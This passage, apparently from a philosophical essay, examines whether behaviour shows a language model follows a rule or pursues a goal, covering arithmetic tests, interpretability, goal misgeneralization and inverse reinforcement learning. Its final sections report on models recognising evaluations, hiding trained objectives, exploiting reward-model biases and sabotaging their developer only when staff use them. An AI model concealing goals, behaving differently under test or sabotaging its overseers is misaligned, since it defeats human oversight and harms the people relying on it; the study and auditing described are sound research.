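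A similar gap appeared when the models answered yes-or-no geometry questions with the relevant test supplied. OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but supported it with a sound derivation only 17.6 per cent of the time.

The Kripkean argument at the start of the paper implies that no result on these tests could have established that a model had acquired a rule, because the tests are finite too. They are useful for ruling out particular rival explanations, including some that a test of final answers would miss.

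### Letters for digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 models for signs of rule-learning, using 100,000 sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴. They reasoned that a system applying the rule should do equally well when arbitrary letters replace the digits, give the same answer to A + B and B + A, and not improve as the numbers get longer.

When letters replaced the digits in addition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81 per cent to 7.51 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 98.92 to 16.14. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule. No network could store the sums for all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of numbers, so the patterns would have to be smaller pieces that the network combines. The test also isn't quite fair as a measure of understanding. A person who had to add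 in an unfamiliar code without pencil and paper would make many mistakes too, and we wouldn't conclude from them that she had never understood addition.

Llama3.1-8B got A + B right and B + A wrong in 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, but the paper doesn't compare this with the number expected by chance. The model's overall accuracy was only 43 per cent, so if its errors on the two orders were unrelated, we would expect about 12,300 such pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the observed number was 7,442 and the expected number is about 7,100. So the reversals show little beyond the fact that these models often got sums wrong.

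The figures do give some evidence about the kind of error, though. The child who forgot to carry would get both 15 + 27 and 27 + 15 wrong, but the models' errors show little sign of a common fault like this. Random word choice can't explain the errors either, because the figures come from tests in which a model always picks its most probable continuation.

Yan and colleagues also put the rules of addition into the prompt, with examples. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74 per cent to between 38 and 55 per cent, depending on the prompt. Wittgenstein's remarks on signposts make this less surprising, because a written rule, like a signpost, is another sign that one has to know how to use.

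Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better with letters. On one measure of adding digits by column, the ordinary Llama3.1-8B dropped from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent with letters, but a version trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, dropped only from 46 to 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, still fell from 89 to 20. Another language model marked these column scores, so they also depend on its judgement. Failure with letters therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained and whether it can write out its working.

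Neither study gave the models a calculator or let them run programs. A model that can run a program can get the exact sum of two numbers with thousands of digits from one line of code. The network still has to recognise that the problem calls for addition, copy the numbers correctly and notice an absurd result. Most of the models in both studies were also small or have since been outperformed by newer systems. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest systems of late 2026 can add, with or without tools. They do show that a model can answer familiar sums almost perfectly and still fail when the notation changes, even though the rule stays the same.

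### Two ways round a clock

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) reports that research on multi-digit addition has supported both the view that language models learn a general method and the view that they rely on something like a look-up table. If a network is small enough, researchers can inspect its internal workings to see which it uses.

The usual example for distinguishing memorisation from computing a rule is addition modulo a fixed number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses addition modulo 5, which has only 25 possible pairs of inputs. A system that had memorised the answer to every pair except 2 and 4 would have no stored answer for that pair, whereas a system that computes the rule would answer 1. Both would answer the other 24 correctly.

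In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned addition modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible pairs. It represented each number as points on circles, like hours on a dial, and added the angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts that the network first memorised its training examples, then developed this general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised. Its performance on the training examples was already almost perfect before the method took over. In this respect the network resembles Wittgenstein's pianola more than his pupil who learns to read, because Nanda's group could follow the mechanism as it formed while the training answers stayed the same.

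*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses this case against people who say that language models only memorise. The case shows that networks of this general type can do more than memorise. But it is weak evidence about what a language model does with a question in English, because the network had a single task with under 13,000 possible inputs.

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes reach the same modular sums by another method. Such a network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour dial, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling this direction gives 6, which is the sum. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 4 and 10, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different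 orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong's group called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. Like Quine's two grammars, they can agree on every possible case, so testing more sums would not tell the networks apart. Less direct evidence can, because the strength of the signal for the correct answer tends to vary with the distance between the two numbers in a network that averages, but not in one that adds angles. Still, it would be odd to say that the two networks follow different rules, since both carry out modular addition, only by different methods, as two people might work out 99 × 7 in different ways.

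### How a language model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced part of the model with components that are easier to interpret, and traced how these components influenced one another on particular prompts.

Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is somewhere in the nineties. The other works out the last digit, using components that act like an entry in a small table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, because it is the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. Neither path has a step that corresponds to writing down a 5 and carrying a 1.

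The components for the last digit were also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began. This meets the requirement in Davies's account of tacit knowledge that a whole pattern of responses have a common cause. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the mechanism in other language models in more deflationary terms, as a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons, with no general algorithm. The two descriptions are closer than they sound. Schoolchildren also rely on a small table of memorised sums, and their method is general because of the way they combine its entries. An estimate accurate to within ten is enough for two-digit numbers, but it would be very hard to produce for twenty-digit numbers.

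When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests in its summary of the research that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

In McDowell's argument, the pupil's remark "Look, I'm adding 2 each time" is more behaviour, which leaves open what rule he is following. The model's report is entirely wrong about the mechanism, but it is still a good justification because it shows why 95 is correct. On Kusch's reading, Kripke wanted a single state that both justifies the speaker's answer and leads her to it. In this model, separate processes produce the answer and the reasons for it. The same may happen in people. Someone who saw at once that the answer was 95 might well recite the method she learned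 at school if her teacher asked how she got it.

The findings depend on the substitute being faithful to the original network. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### More than one explanation of the same network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, usually by altering them and observing the effect. Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether its methods pick out a single explanation. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that the data and the stated assumptions determine uniquely. The behaviour of Moore's sealed box was identifiable from its answers in this sense, once the experimenter knew how many states the box could have.

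Researchers trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network learned the function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is also the digit that a binary adder writes when there is no incoming carry. There are different ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

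Researchers have two main ways to find out which method a network uses. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then try to work out what each piece does. Others start with a candidate method and look for places in the network that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the method, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

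Both strategies gave too many answers. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and the same circuit had several consistent interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate methods, the network passed the intervention test perfectly for both, and each could be matched to several different places in the network.

Inspecting a system's internals rules out many hypotheses, and it separated the Clock from the Pizza, but it does not remove the quus problem. The eight-bit adder gave different sums depending on whether a high voltage stood for 1 or 0. Someone who interprets a network faces a similar choice at every unit, since she decides which levels of activity count as "both inputs are 1". If she may choose freely, it is not surprising that more than one method fits.

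XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell two methods apart. A harder task allows many more interventions, but a bigger network also has many more places to look for an explanation, and the XOR experiment can't show which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues discuss settling for explanations that predict what a network will do and help people change it, even if those explanations aren't unique. That would probably satisfy an engineer, but it would be less satisfactory to someone who says that a particular state guides the answer, because an incompatible explanation might have passed the same tests.

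### Potemkin understanding

Addition has an exact rule, but people more often credit language models with understanding concepts such as rhyme or second cousins. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when a good exam result justifies attributing such understanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. One interpretation is correct. People's misinterpretations are few and orderly. For example, a person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An exam for people can therefore be short. It needs only a "keystone" set, a minimal set of questions that a person can answer without error only if they have the correct interpretation. If a model can misinterpret concepts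 in ways that people don't, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

A potemkin is a quus-like rival that fits the observed cases, which here are the keystone. The definition also makes explicit that the teacher was relying on her knowledge that children don't go wrong in quus-like ways. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models in general.

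Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the main evidence of understanding, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

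After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing examples and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The paper's failure rate for classification is 0.55, but this is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing between yes and no, so the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples.

In a second experiment, models wrote answers to questions they had made up and then graded them. One model correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. The models' grades disagreed with their answers 31 per cent of the time, or 0.62 on the same kind of scale. The paper calls this a lower bound, because the same mistake made in both answering and grading would go unnoticed. That is right only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding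 the concept, and some could be slips, such as losing track of a generation.

The larger weakness is that the comparison with people rests on an assumption. Many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, which suggests that the definition isn't a keystone for people either, and that a model can fail in the same way without being unlike people. The paper concedes that one might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it. It therefore tried longer keystones that included some correct classifications, and these improved the results only modestly. But to succeed, a model then had to get ten more questions right, which a student who is right nine times in ten would manage only about 35 per cent of the time. The paper supports its claim about people with examples of mistakes that they supposedly wouldn't make.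 Testing students on the same questions would have been more convincing.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion from behaviour alone. They prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate from its choices how its environment works.

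The environment has finitely many states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A "world model" is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives goals such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in the sequence. The only assumption about the agent is that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

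An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70 per cent of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent signals its choice by its first action. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 95. As we raise k, its choice will change at around 70, so we can estimate the probability without pressing the button ourselves.

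The theorem limits the error in each estimate. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the limit on the error is about 0.10. With n = 1,000 it falls to about 0.02. The limit is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at n = 50 could be 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can be very capable and still know little about unlikely outcomes. A second theorem shows that an agent's choices about goals settled by the next step reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect at those goals.

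Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agent mastered deeper goals.

The proof requires that the agent can observe the whole state, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

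The word "contain" may suggest more than the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's policy, meaning the full pattern of its choices, encodes a world model. They don't claim to have shown that the agent uses this model to plan, or to have recovered the picture of the world that the agent itself works from. Since the theorem concerns only choices, it applies to anything that makes them. A giant table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, although, like Block's conversation machine, it would only look things up.

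The theorem is consistent with the potemkin results because it assumes competence across the range of tasks, which a model that can define a rhyme scheme but not produce one lacks. When an agent does have that competence, the theorem implies that someone who knows all of its choices can work out the probability that the lamp will light. She still can't tell from those choices whether the agent ever considers that probability.

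### Following a rule or only according with it

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that correct answers don't show that a language model is applying a rule. On its account, a model that completes a syllogism about human mortality is predicting a likely sequence of words rather than executing the rule that all humans are mortal. It cites as evidence that performance drops sharply when a puzzle reverses the usual meanings or uses invented nouns, and that models that produce the right final grid in a visual puzzle often fail the intermediate steps that should lead to it.

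The evidence is relevant, but predicting words is compatible with executing a rule. "Predicting a likely continuation" describes the task a model is trained to do and leaves open how the model does it. Nanda's network, for example, also only predicted the next symbol, and it did so using trigonometry.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested whether models judge violations of rules as people do. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. A quiet dog would break the wording of such a rule without defeating its purpose, while a screeching parrot would defeat the purpose without breaking the wording. The researchers wrote new stories that went online only after the models had finished training, so a match with people's judgements could not come from memorised answers alone. A sceptic can reply that the new stories have the same structure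 as the old ones. Judging whether someone else broke a rule is also different from following one.

More experiments of this kind would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also disagree about what following a rule requires. Those who follow Chomsky or Davies think the right kind of internal structure is enough. Budding argues on this basis that language models can have tacit knowledge. The components that handle a final 6 and a final 9 in many different contexts are the sort of evidence she needs.

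Others require that the rule matter to the one who follows it. Wright's modest condition was a willingness to accept correction. A chatbot that writes 1004 after 1000 will usually apologise and write 1002 when a user objects. But language models are also known to give way when the user is wrong, and a pupil who crossed out 1002 as readily as 1004 would show little commitment to the rule "add 2". On McDowell's view, a person learns to follow a rule through training in a custom. A language model has learned from an enormous record of people adding, explaining and correcting one another. It is hard to say whether this makes it a participant in the custom or only a reader of the record, since McDowell developed his account for creatures who grow up within the custom.

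Quine's standard is easier to apply. He said that a rule guides someone if she can state it and it causes what she does. Language models can state the rule for addition. One can test whether the statement affects the answer by changing a carry halfway through a model's written working and seeing if the sum changes too. If it does, the working is helping to produce the answer, as it does for a child adding on paper. The answer does not always follow from the working, since Qwen3-32B wrote a row of zeros and still answered 96,460.

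## Attributing goals to artificial systems from their conduct

A sum has a right answer, so anyone can check a language model's arithmetic without asking what the model was trying to do. But AI systems also play games, run code and use other people's computers. People who watch a system do these things usually want to know what goal it is pursuing, because the goal would help them predict what it will do in new situations.

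A goal, like a rule, covers endless cases, and an observer sees only a few of them. An agent may also pursue its goal badly, so its actions depend on both its goal and its skill. Kripke's example of Smith, who forgets to carry, is a mild version of this problem, because his answers also fit a function without carrying. A teacher can usually conclude that such a pupil is adding badly, since nearly all the pupils she meets are trying to add. With an unfamiliar machine, an observer may know neither its goal nor its skill.

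### Rewards that fit any conduct

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the full pattern of its choices, so that it collects more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from the policy to a reward function that would make the policy a good one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

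Many different reward functions fit the same conduct. Suppose a bee always goes to blue flowers when it could have gone to yellow ones. A reward of 1 for blue and 0 for yellow would explain this. So would 5 and 2, but this difference is harmless because both functions rank the flowers in the same order. A reward of 0 for both is a more serious problem. It makes every policy equally good, so always choosing blue is still optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often use this example, a constant reward that rationalises any optimal behaviour, to show that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer. Preferring simple explanations makes things worse, since hardly any function is simpler than a constant.

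Some early methods exclude a constant reward by looking for the reward under which the bee's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, because under a constant reward that margin is zero. Another remedy is to watch the bee in other surroundings, with red flowers or more distant blue ones. But both remedies assume that the bee is good at getting what it is after.

### A maximiser and a minimiser who both drink tea

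Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent using a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees the policy and has to infer both R and p.

Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and a woman always presses tea. There are at least three possible explanations for her behaviour.

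| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Button she presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Presses tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

In the first row, she wants tea and gets it. In the second, she would be better off with coffee but always chooses what is worst for her. In the third, nothing matters to her and she presses tea anyway. The reversal in the second row is possible for any agent. Suppose a planner p with a reward R produces some policy. A second planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative produces the same policy when given −R.

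Watching her on more mornings won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy and can predict every press. These explanations never diverge, unlike the pupil's odd rule and "add 2", which diverge at 1000. Quine's two grammars never diverge either, but here the choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose the drink she prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other. A helper who always brings tea loses the full 1 if the second row is true. A helper who tosses a coin loses a half on average whichever row is true, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same figure, which says that whatever the helper does, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the worst possible loss.

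Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the pair in the second row is hardly more complicated than the pair in the first. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding instructions to reverse two signs turns a program for the first pair into a program for the second, so the two programs are almost equally long, and simplicity gives no basis for choosing between an agent's reward and its exact opposite.

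They also argue that the true explanation of a human being is probably more complicated than the silly ones. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the pair in the third row contains little more than that. A realistic pair also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. In one experiment they mention, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to be based on somebody's view of what counts as irrational, and such views vary between cultures and even within one person over time.

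This second argument is weaker than the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer its conclusion only as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair can be written in one character and everything else takes a million characters, so they have to restrict the result to languages that seem reasonable.

We can also reject the perfect minimiser in the second row because tending to pursue something seems to be part of wanting it. If the woman never goes for coffee, hesitates or complains, it is hard to see what could make coffee the thing she wants. The same argument does not settle more ordinary cases. A smoker says that he wants to give up, then lights another cigarette. He may want cigarettes and be good at getting them, or he may want to stop and keep giving in. Both descriptions give him a goal that he pursues some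 of the time, so the argument rules out neither. A friend carrying cigarettes would act differently depending on which description she believed.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that observation alone cannot supply these.

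The boldest assumption is that people always choose what they most want. Economists who infer preferences from purchases often rely on it, and it works tolerably well for tea, but it implies that the smoker has no wish to stop. A more forgiving assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. On the usual version, if d is the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee, then

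P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how consistently the person follows her preference. If she chooses tea on 73 per cent of mornings, βd must be about 1. When β is 1, this makes tea better than coffee by 1. When β is 2, it makes tea better by a half. And when β is −1, coffee is better by 1 and she tends to choose the worse drink. So the conduct fixes only the product of the two unknowns. Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out the minimiser, and assuming a value for β settles the size of the preference as well. In longer tasks, where one choice affects the next, the observer may also have to watch the agent in sufficiently different surroundings to recover its reward up to an added constant.

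The formula treats mistakes as random, but the smoker may reliably overvalue whatever is available now. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for this by building particular biases into the model and estimating them together with the preferences. This is an improvement if the researcher has thought of the relevant bias.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. McDowell says something similar about the teacher, whose confidence in her pupil depends on ways of responding that they share. An observer of an artificial system can't simply borrow these assumptions, because they are assumptions about people.

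### The coin at the end of the level

Unlike an observer of bees, the builder of an artificial system knows which reward she trained it on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the system may not adopt that reward as its goal.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. Throughout training it lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Then the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin on the way. It had kept its skill but was using it for something other than what the researchers had rewarded.

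On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" required the same behaviour, so nobody could have told from those levels which goal the agent had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is easier to learn. This bias is similar to the one that leads most children to learn "add 2", but here it favoured the wrong hypothesis.

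A test with the coin moved also needs careful interpretation, because an agent can touch the coin in passing. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often such contact would happen, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent carried on past the coin to the right, and its slightly higher rate might only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

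"Run to the right" is itself a hypothesis. The agent might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, but further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made this choice wrong, because the reward had always gone to something that was both yellow and a line. Only the researchers could say which of the two features they had meant.

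More varied training helped. The agents went for the coin much more often when it lay in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the prize always lay in a region near the top right corner, Langosco's agents kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

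### Having a goal and being predictable

Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that just fails. They compare two explanations of the path a system takes. One is that the system is an agent with some goal, and the other is that it is a "device" that follows a fixed policy without aiming at anything. If the path is more probable under the first explanation, they count the conduct as goal-directed.

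Suppose a robot passes ten two-way junctions and takes the turning towards its charger each time. If it has the goal of reaching the charger and gets each turning right with a probability of 0.95, the chance of this path is about 0.60. If it turns at random, the chance is about 0.001, so the path is about 600 times more likely if the robot has the goal. But if the observer thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that a robot without the goal is wired to make exactly these ten turns, the ratio falls to about 55. The observer's verdict therefore depends on which devices they thought likely beforehand, as the teacher's verdict on her pupil depended on her odds of 900 to 1.

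In "True Believers" (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by attributing them to it. One could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its circuits or its program, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win and work out the best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. If it works reliably over a wide range of cases, then on his view the computer really does want to win.

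Not everything that can be described as having a goal is an agent. Dennett considers a lectern, which one could credit with a desire to stay exactly where it is. This attribution predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which everyone already knew. Attributing a goal to the chess player is justified because it allows predictions that would be hard to make without it.

Dennett's view also makes the case of the woman who drinks tea easy to settle. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is more or less rational and attributes the desires that a rational agent in its position would have, so the perfect minimiser is not a rival hypothesis for Dennett. Armstrong and Mindermann could say that he has built in a normative assumption. He would presumably agree, since he thought that attributing beliefs and desires depended on assuming rationality.

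Dennett's account is harder to apply to the CoinRun agent before anyone moved the coin. Attributing either goal to the agent, reaching the coin or running to the right, predicted its conduct perfectly. But a reliable prediction also has to hold in cases that haven't come up, and the agent would have run past a coin placed in the middle of the level. So "run to the right" was the better attribution all along, although nobody could have known it then. An observer who accepts Dennett's account of what it takes to have a goal still has to find out what the system would do in untested cases.

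Block would object that the account attributes goals too readily, since his table of conversations is as predictable as Aunt Bertha, whom it imitates, but has no goals. Someone deciding whether to let a system run a power station needs to know whether the attributed goal will keep predicting what the system does, so this disagreement matters less to her than to a philosopher of mind.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

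In a January 2025 article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claimed to have a proof about "aligned" language models, meaning those that behave in accordance with human values. He says that whatever goals people program into a model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of those goals until it misbehaves. In his view, safety testing can at best give the illusion that the problem has been solved.

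One argument draws on Goodman's grue and Kripke's quus. For every aligned function that the tests seem to confirm, infinitely many misaligned functions fit the same results. Many of these are time-limited, so a model that had learned one would behave well until some moment and badly afterwards.

Many abstract functions fit any finite set of correct answers, but we can't infer from their number how probable each one is. Suppose a model has passed all its tests and 20 questions remain, each with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable answer. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways of answering them, and only one is acceptable throughout. If all of these were equally probable, the model would have a 50 per cent chance of getting the next question right, however many it had already passed. Researchers routinely check this sort of prediction by holding back some questions during training, and good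 models do far better than chance on them, so the functions are not equally probable.

If knowing something requires ruling out every rival hypothesis, Arvan is right that we cannot know from a model's behaviour that it is aligned, but by that standard nobody knows that a bridge will hold tomorrow. His argument also conflicts with his view that misbehaviour would reveal a misaligned model. An agent with a good goal can pursue it badly, so a harmful act also fits endless hypotheses on which the goal was good.

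Another reply is that real models are finite. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input can respond to only finitely many inputs, and Moore's bounds show that a finite test can settle how a machine of limited size will behave. This helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 items, and any of them could open a lock like the one in the adder. Finite size does help with Arvan's time-limited functions, though. A network with no clock cannot start misbehaving on a certain date unless its input indicates the date, and testers can put false dates in the input.

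Testers can also settle for showing that failures are probably rare. If a model failed on at least one use in 1,000, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests. But passing them all does not exclude a failure rate of one in a million, which would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

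Looking inside the model might reveal what random tests would miss. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that developers should make models easier to interpret from the start, because fluent and useful answers leave it unclear whether a model is reasoning soundly, relying on accidental correlations or pursuing a misaligned goal. It admits that the methods are hard to scale up and that a network's internal representations may not match human concepts. Arvan correctly replies that researchers also have to interpret a network's insides from finite observations, and Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. But internal evidence can be useful without singling out one explanation. An engineer who found a hundred unexplained states in an adder would have good reason not to install it, even if she couldn't say what they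 were for.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation with 3,000 tests assumed that the tests were a random sample of the model's uses. This assumption fails if the model can detect when it is being tested and then behaves differently. In that case, many clean tests might show only how it behaves in tests.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published work with OpenAI on training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue their own aims. The training had the models read and reason about a set of principles before acting. According to OpenAI, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models also wrote more often, in their reasoning before acting, that they might be in a test. This rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3, and from 0.9 to 5.5 per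 cent for o4-mini.

OpenAI warned that this awareness might account for some of the improvement. o3's covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while it mentioned being tested in only 4.5 per cent of cases. If the two sets of rates cover similar cases, most of the fall would need another explanation, even if every case in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. For o4-mini the fall was 8.4 points and the rate of awareness 5.5 per cent, so awareness could account for a larger share. These rough estimates cover only awareness that the models put into words. A model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

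The effect also appeared without anti-scheming training. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve its capabilities. The rate at which the model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Part of this increase could come from a greater readiness to mention such thoughts. The effect doesn't seem to be an accident of the training examples, at least in the anti-scheming work. A researcher from that project says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the rate still went up when the team removed the examples that showed awareness of being tested.

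*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, by March 2026, awareness of being evaluated had already affected the results of alignment tests. When a model responds to signs that it is in a test, the observer's procedure affects the behaviour she is observing. The teacher didn't have this problem with her pupil, because the sums she set didn't change the rule he was following. The observer can make her tests look more like ordinary use, or study records of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

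### Audits with a known answer

Usually, nobody can check whether an attribution of a goal is correct. A researcher can get round this by deliberately giving a model a goal and seeing whether other people find it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams in that study investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it to exploit the systematic biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. They had also trained it to conceal this.

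The model conceals its goal, so auditors cannot rely on its own account of what it is doing. This makes the goal harder to identify than in CoinRun, where the agent's conduct revealed its goal once someone moved the coin. Sheshadri and colleagues say the exercise was useful for evaluating auditing methods, and they have released a copy of the model and its training data so that others can test their own methods.

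Anthropic later ran a blind exercise of the same kind with three versions of one of its models, which it had trained to sabotage the company. The models deleted data, made damaging changes to code or gave unhelpful answers. They generally did this only when Anthropic's own staff were using them, so an auditor who tested them as an ordinary customer would have seen little wrong. Their policies were quus-like alternatives to honest assistance, differing from it mainly on the company's internal work. Anthropic did not train these models to evade the auditors, which makes them easier to catch than a saboteur trying to hide.

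An audit that uses a planted goal measures how often a method finds that goal. Confidence in the method for other models depends on whether goals that arise by accident in training leave similar traces. The people who plant a goal also know how to describe it, but an accidental goal may have no description as neat as "exploit the biases of reward models".

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

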